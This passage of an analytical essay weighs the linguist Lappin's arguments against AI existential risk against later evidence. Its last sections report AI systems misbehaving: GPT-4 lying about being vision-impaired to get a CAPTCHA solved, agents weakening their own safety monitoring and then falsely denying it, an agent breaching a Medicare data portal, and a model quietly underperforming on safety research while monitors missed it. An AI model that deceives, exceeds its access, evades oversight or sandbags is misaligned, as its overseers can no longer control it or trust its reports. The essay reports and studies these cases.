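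The problems that GPT-4o failed to solve are closely related to 3-SAT. Solving a particular problem takes a different skill from discovering a method for all of them, and a good theorist might also fail to find the shortest route through 20 cities without a computer. So low scores on these problems were a poor guide to whether AI could make discoveries about them.

What language models could do changed quickly even within 2026. In August, Anthropic described asking an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, and a longer second attempt yielded a new lower bound but no proof. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis. The result is weaker evidence of what an LLM can do alone, since Alpöge guided the search. Claude made a crucial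 suggestion late in the argument, according to his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Lappin could still cite several points in his favour. OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given in the October project. Scientific American wrote that one AI proof "just followed and combined methods humans had tried before", and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions. Many of the 372 may have had easy solutions, but it is hard to believe that the Riemann hypothesis did, since mathematicians had failed to settle it for 167 years. The largest question in the field, P versus NP, remains open. It is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

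The computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubts that AI will settle it soon. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that settling it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But in the same post he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was far from being able to fill in the details of his proofs. He had not imagined that within five years AI would be finding the proofs itself.

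A better defence of Lappin is that mathematics suits LLMs unusually well, because its problems are precise and a computer can check the answers. A lawyer who needs real precedents, or a manager who has to plan around unreliable people, has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that LLMs have stopped inventing facts or that they reason equally well about everything. But it does make "pattern recognition" a poor description of their limits, because either these models do more than recognise patterns, or recognising patterns is enough to refute a hypothesis that experts had trusted for 27 years.

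### Aircraft and birds

Lappin's own aircraft analogy leads to the same conclusion. He used it in 2017, with Dubhashi, and again in 2023 to illustrate that a machine can do a task well without doing it as a living creature does.

If so, the fact that LLMs process information differently from people doesn't by itself limit what they can do. This conclusion extends Lappin's argument about the usefulness of today's networks to the capabilities of future ones, and he does not draw it himself. Some of the differences he reports in 2026 are advantages for LLMs. He suggests that they handle complicated sentences better than people partly because they can keep far more of the preceding text available, while people have to filter and forget.

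The analogy has limits. A jet is faster than a sparrow but can't land on a twig, and a machine that works differently from people may have weaknesses that people lack. Lappin also bases his doubts about reasoning on low scores as well as differences in processing, and the analogy doesn't answer the low scores. It does make his argument depend on them, and GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence about its successors.

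The distinction matters for existential risk because Bostrom's argument depends on how well a machine plans, not on how it does so. A paper clip machine that planned by matching patterns would be no safer than one that reasoned like a person, if its plans worked. To show that LLMs will never plan well enough, a critic would need to identify something they lack that more training or a better design can't supply. Lappin identifies no such thing in either paper.

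## The 2024 lectures and 2025 book on imagined and real dangers

Lappin returned to the subject of catastrophe in three public lectures at Queen Mary in autumn 2024. The programme in Queen Mary University of London's *Understanding the AI Revolution* (2024) lists a lecture on the history of AI on 15 October, one on "Dangers Imagined and Real" on 29 October, and one on public policy on 12 November. The second lecture reused the title of the 2017 article.

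The lectures presented the main ideas of a book for general readers. Polity was going to publish it with the subtitle "Neither Catastrophe nor Redemption", but CRC Press published it in June 2025 as *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution: Between Catastrophe and Utopia*. The book is 124 pages long and has a chapter called "Risks Imagined" followed by one called "Risks Actual".

### Existing systems and likely ones

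*Understanding Artificial Intelligence Lecture 2* (Queen Mary University of London, 2024) argues in its abstract that apocalyptic scenarios "generally lack clear factual grounding" in what existing AI systems, or those likely to emerge in the foreseeable future, can do. It adds that people underrate the harm AI is already causing because they concentrate on these dramatic but unlikely events. In its description of the 2025 book, the university calls the fear of superintelligence "disproportionate" and partly blames "scientifically baseless commentary" for playing down the real damage. According to the publisher's announcement, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, Lappin sets the fear aside because it has no basis in the engineering of current systems.

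The university's and the publisher's descriptions include his conclusion but not his argument for it. He was probably thinking of the weaknesses in inference and factual accuracy that he described in 2023.

A claim about the systems likely to emerge can't yet be checked, so it needs some reason to think that today's weaknesses will last. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, offered such reasons a month after the book came out. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also describes the gains from larger training runs as diminishing, and says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

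The remark about technicians was out of date within about fifteen months, when METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. The survey's findings have held up better, though its question was about scaling up the approaches of early 2025, and companies change their approaches. In its commentary, Brookings also drew a milder conclusion than Lappin's, putting present harms first but accepting that developers will eventually have to deal with existential risk.

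### From jobs to monopolies

In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin had named one real danger, automation. They cited "various reports" that up to 50% of jobs in economies like those of the United States and Sweden could disappear over the next few decades, and said that accountants and medical and legal consultants were at risk too. They also said that automation would widen the wealth gap between the people who design, build, market and own the systems and everyone else, and that governments had no plausible plan for the upheaval.

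Dubhashi and Lappin argued, following the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, that AI is a general-purpose technology that affects many parts of the economy, so displaced workers may have nowhere to go. They were answering the usual argument that new technology creates new jobs, as when factories took in unemployed farm workers. They saw some hope in partnerships between people and machines, but did not think these would be enough. Their example of such a partnership was chess, where they said the strongest player was a human team using computers.

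By 2025 Lappin had a much longer list of dangers, which also included corporate concentration, environmental damage, biased decisions in health care, hiring and finance, disinformation, hate speech, and the use of copyrighted work to train AI. On concentration, he cites the fact that companies produced 32 major machine learning models in 2022 and universities only three, which supports his 2023 complaint about corporate control of research.

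Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable models at over 90%, so by this rough measure little has changed since the earlier count of 32 out of 35 (91%). The report's other findings bear more directly on Lappin's complaint. A small number of organisations increasingly dominate the frontier and withhold more about how they train their models, and almost all the computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan. A university researcher who wants to study the best systems therefore has less information to work with than the count of models suggests.

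On energy, the publisher's announcement gives about 50 gigawatt hours for training GPT-4, as much as thousands of American households use in a year. It also has chip factories consuming "up to 100 megawatts per hour", which garbles the unit, because a megawatt is already a rate. If a factory draws 100 megawatts, it uses

50,000 megawatt hours ÷ 100 megawatts = 500 hours' worth of electricity,

or GPT-4's whole training run, in about three weeks. Training one model is a small part of the problem, then, and Lappin was right to count the manufacture of chips as well.

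MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) summarises Stanford's finding that workforce disruption has "moved from prediction to reality" and is hitting young workers first. This supports the direction of the 2017 warning but falls far short of showing that half of all jobs will disappear.

The job estimate was a forecast, and an odd one for an article that dismissed superintelligence partly because AI was narrow. The AI of 2017 could not do a legal consultant's work, so expecting that AI might replace such people within a few decades meant expecting it to become much more general. That is still well short of superintelligence, and automation had already begun, but the article accepted a large extrapolation about jobs while rejecting Bostrom's.

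Lappin's warning about disinformation is a forecast too. He says that people could soon find it hard to separate fact from malicious fiction, and that the shared beliefs holding society together would then give way to "doubt, recrimination, and chaos". By June 2026 he could cite more evidence, writing in his paper on LLMs and people that email scams, dubious scientific articles and fraudulent news reports had flourished because LLMs can mass-produce believable text. Scams are already doing harm, but the social chaos he describes is still something that might happen. Lappin's division between actual and imagined risks therefore puts some future dangers on each side, according to how likely he finds them. That is reasonable, but he then needs to justify his judgements of likelihood.

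### Regulation by trade agreement

The remedy Dubhashi and Lappin proposed in 2017 was rather vague. They wanted scientifically literate government planners to work with technologists in industry. Lappin's 2025 proposals are more definite, and the main one is international regulation of technology companies. He argues that individual countries lack the resources and enforcement powers to regulate these companies alone, and suggests imposing the rules through trade agreements.

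A trade agreement is presumably attractive because a company can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up its customers. But the countries where the largest companies are based would have to agree, and they profit from those companies. Lappin doesn't claim that this is easy, and in the abstract of his third lecture, Queen Mary University of London describes finding efficient ways to constrain the companies as "a complex and challenging task".

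He also wants companies to get copyright holders' consent before training on their work, compensate them, and publish a list of the training material. He thinks self-regulation has failed to curb disinformation and hate speech, and that governments should therefore act while protecting free expression. For people who lose their jobs, he proposes heavy public investment in services and other forms of employment.

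None of this is aimed at superintelligence. A list of training material would help a novelist find out whether a company had used her books, but it wouldn't reveal a model's goals. An international body that could inspect AI companies and enforce rules on them would also help with superintelligence, but setting one up is the hard part of both efforts.

### What the other side was saying

The people Lappin disagreed with had become much more prominent by then. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments, which more than 30,000 people signed. In May, hundreds of well-known people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled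 relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement and then continued the AI race.

The signatures don't prove that the signatories' worries are justified, but they weaken an argument from authority that Dubhashi and Lappin made in 2017, when they wrote that most leading researchers shared their view. They had relied on a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the field's most eminent researchers, for their claims about the limits of neural networks. In 2023 Bengio signed the March letter and Hinton signed the May statement, while LeCun remained sceptical.

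Hinton's reason was that digital intelligence might become much smarter than people and replace them as "the apex intelligence". Bengio's reason was closer to Bostrom's fourth step. He argued that a generally intelligent system would work out its own subgoals to reach the goals its developers had set, and that a subgoal of survival would create "the most dangerous scenario".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the most extreme position, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. In the podcast episode *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares argues that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes and that the United States, China and other countries should cooperate to stop it. The summary of another interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), mentions "alien drives" that emerge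 from training, and AI systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but nobody writes the model's drives into it or can read them from the numbers afterwards.

This connects Bostrom's argument to how companies build LLMs, a link that Dubhashi and Lappin had found missing in 2017. It also fits Lappin's complaint that LLMs are opaque. But it doesn't establish the claim in the book's title, because someone who doesn't know which drives training produces can't know that they will be fatal.

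In *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models*, a 2024 risk analysis, Baum writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were arguably the first actual AI systems, as opposed to hypothetical ones, to make people worry about a takeover. Häggström's essay from the same year explains that a system that only produces text might still be dangerous because it can persuade people to do things for it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. According to Brookings, the model pretended to be a human with impaired vision, although nobody had told it to lie. The deception was very small and the researchers had set the task, but it shows that a model can use deception to achieve a goal it has been given.

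Häggström also reports that estimates of when AI would be powerful enough to challenge human control had shrunk from decades to often less than ten years, especially in and around the leading laboratories. These estimates should be discounted somewhat, because people who work there have every reason to think their work is very important. Even so, Lappin's statement about the foreseeable future, four months later, contradicted what many of the people building the systems said they expected.

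Häggström complains that critics who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it. This is unfair to Lappin on capabilities, which he has given many reasons to doubt. But neither the lecture abstracts nor the publisher's account of the book contains a reply to the argument about what a very capable system would pursue.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Lappin's complaint about distraction was common. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, calls the people who warn of extinction "the doomsayers" and describes theirs as the loudest perspective in the debate. In an editorial that year, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

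Häggström replies that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI and society, 90 about present harms and 10 about extinction. Then extinction becomes a fashionable topic, and the share about present harms falls to 60%. If the total is still 100, the number of articles about present harms drops from 90 to 60. If the total doubles, the number rises to 120. It stays at 90 if the total grows to 150.

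Which of these happened is an empirical question, and Häggström found two preliminary studies on it. Erich Grunewald found that after extinction made headlines in spring 2023, several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, the field that deals with present harms such as bias, rose substantially over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI became more willing to support action on present harms.

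Neither study settles the matter, as Häggström himself says. ChatGPT had just increased public interest in AI, so concern about bias might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Häggström is also not neutral in the dispute, and writes that his "true heart" is mostly on the safety side. But Lappin needs evidence of crowding out to support his claim, and the little evidence there is points against it.

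Later events give the claim little support. Brookings notes that policymakers had already turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of early 2025, before Lappin's book came out. The public had done the same by March 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If fear of extinction had been a main obstacle to dealing with monopolies, progress should have followed, yet industry still made over 90% of notable models. The obvious alternative explanation is that large companies are hard to regulate regardless of which risks the newspapers discuss.

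Calling concern about the larger danger a distraction assumes that the danger is imaginary. If it is real, the two concerns at worst compete for money and time, as cancer and heart disease do. Hinton called the replacement of humans a more serious threat than bias, but in the same sentence he said that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention. Häggström pointed out that two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, quoted the sentence without that last part. Häggström would like the two camps to unite against people who want no restraints on AI companies. Lappin seems a natural ally, since he wants strict restraints.

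### Misbehaving agents

Most of the best evidence about whether the scenarios have any basis in actual systems came out in the second half of 2026. Lappin appears to have published nothing on the subject since his June paper, so he has not yet commented on this evidence.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). (An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing the web and running programs.) In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

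Four days later OpenAI described two cases that are closer to what Bostrom had in mind. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

In his June paper, Lappin warns against attributing "animate agency" to LLMs, and he could fairly say that words like "rogue" do this. But Bostrom's argument requires only that a system remove an obstacle because doing so helps with a task, and these incidents are at least consistent with that. They don't show that the agents sought power in general or could have kept it. Nineteen published cases are little evidence of how common such incidents are, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks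 its agents carried out or how many cases went unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a test of the GPT-6 Astra model, which staff had seen abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when helping with some safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was to make AI safer, a drop of more than a third. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

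The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. So the model was hardly plotting against its makers. The worrying part is that it did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Companies that plan to use AI to make later AI safe need to know when it is doing worse work than it can.

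These findings make it hard to argue that misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers want, has no basis in existing systems. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because causing it would also require a system capable of catastrophic damage. METR considered that question in its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July.

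That statement supports Lappin as far as existing systems are concerned. But METR reached its judgement mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training (training intended to make models pursue what people want). It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review doesn't imply that superintelligence is near, but it does mean that the low risk depends mostly on what the models can't yet do, and METR estimates that they are now improving faster than before.
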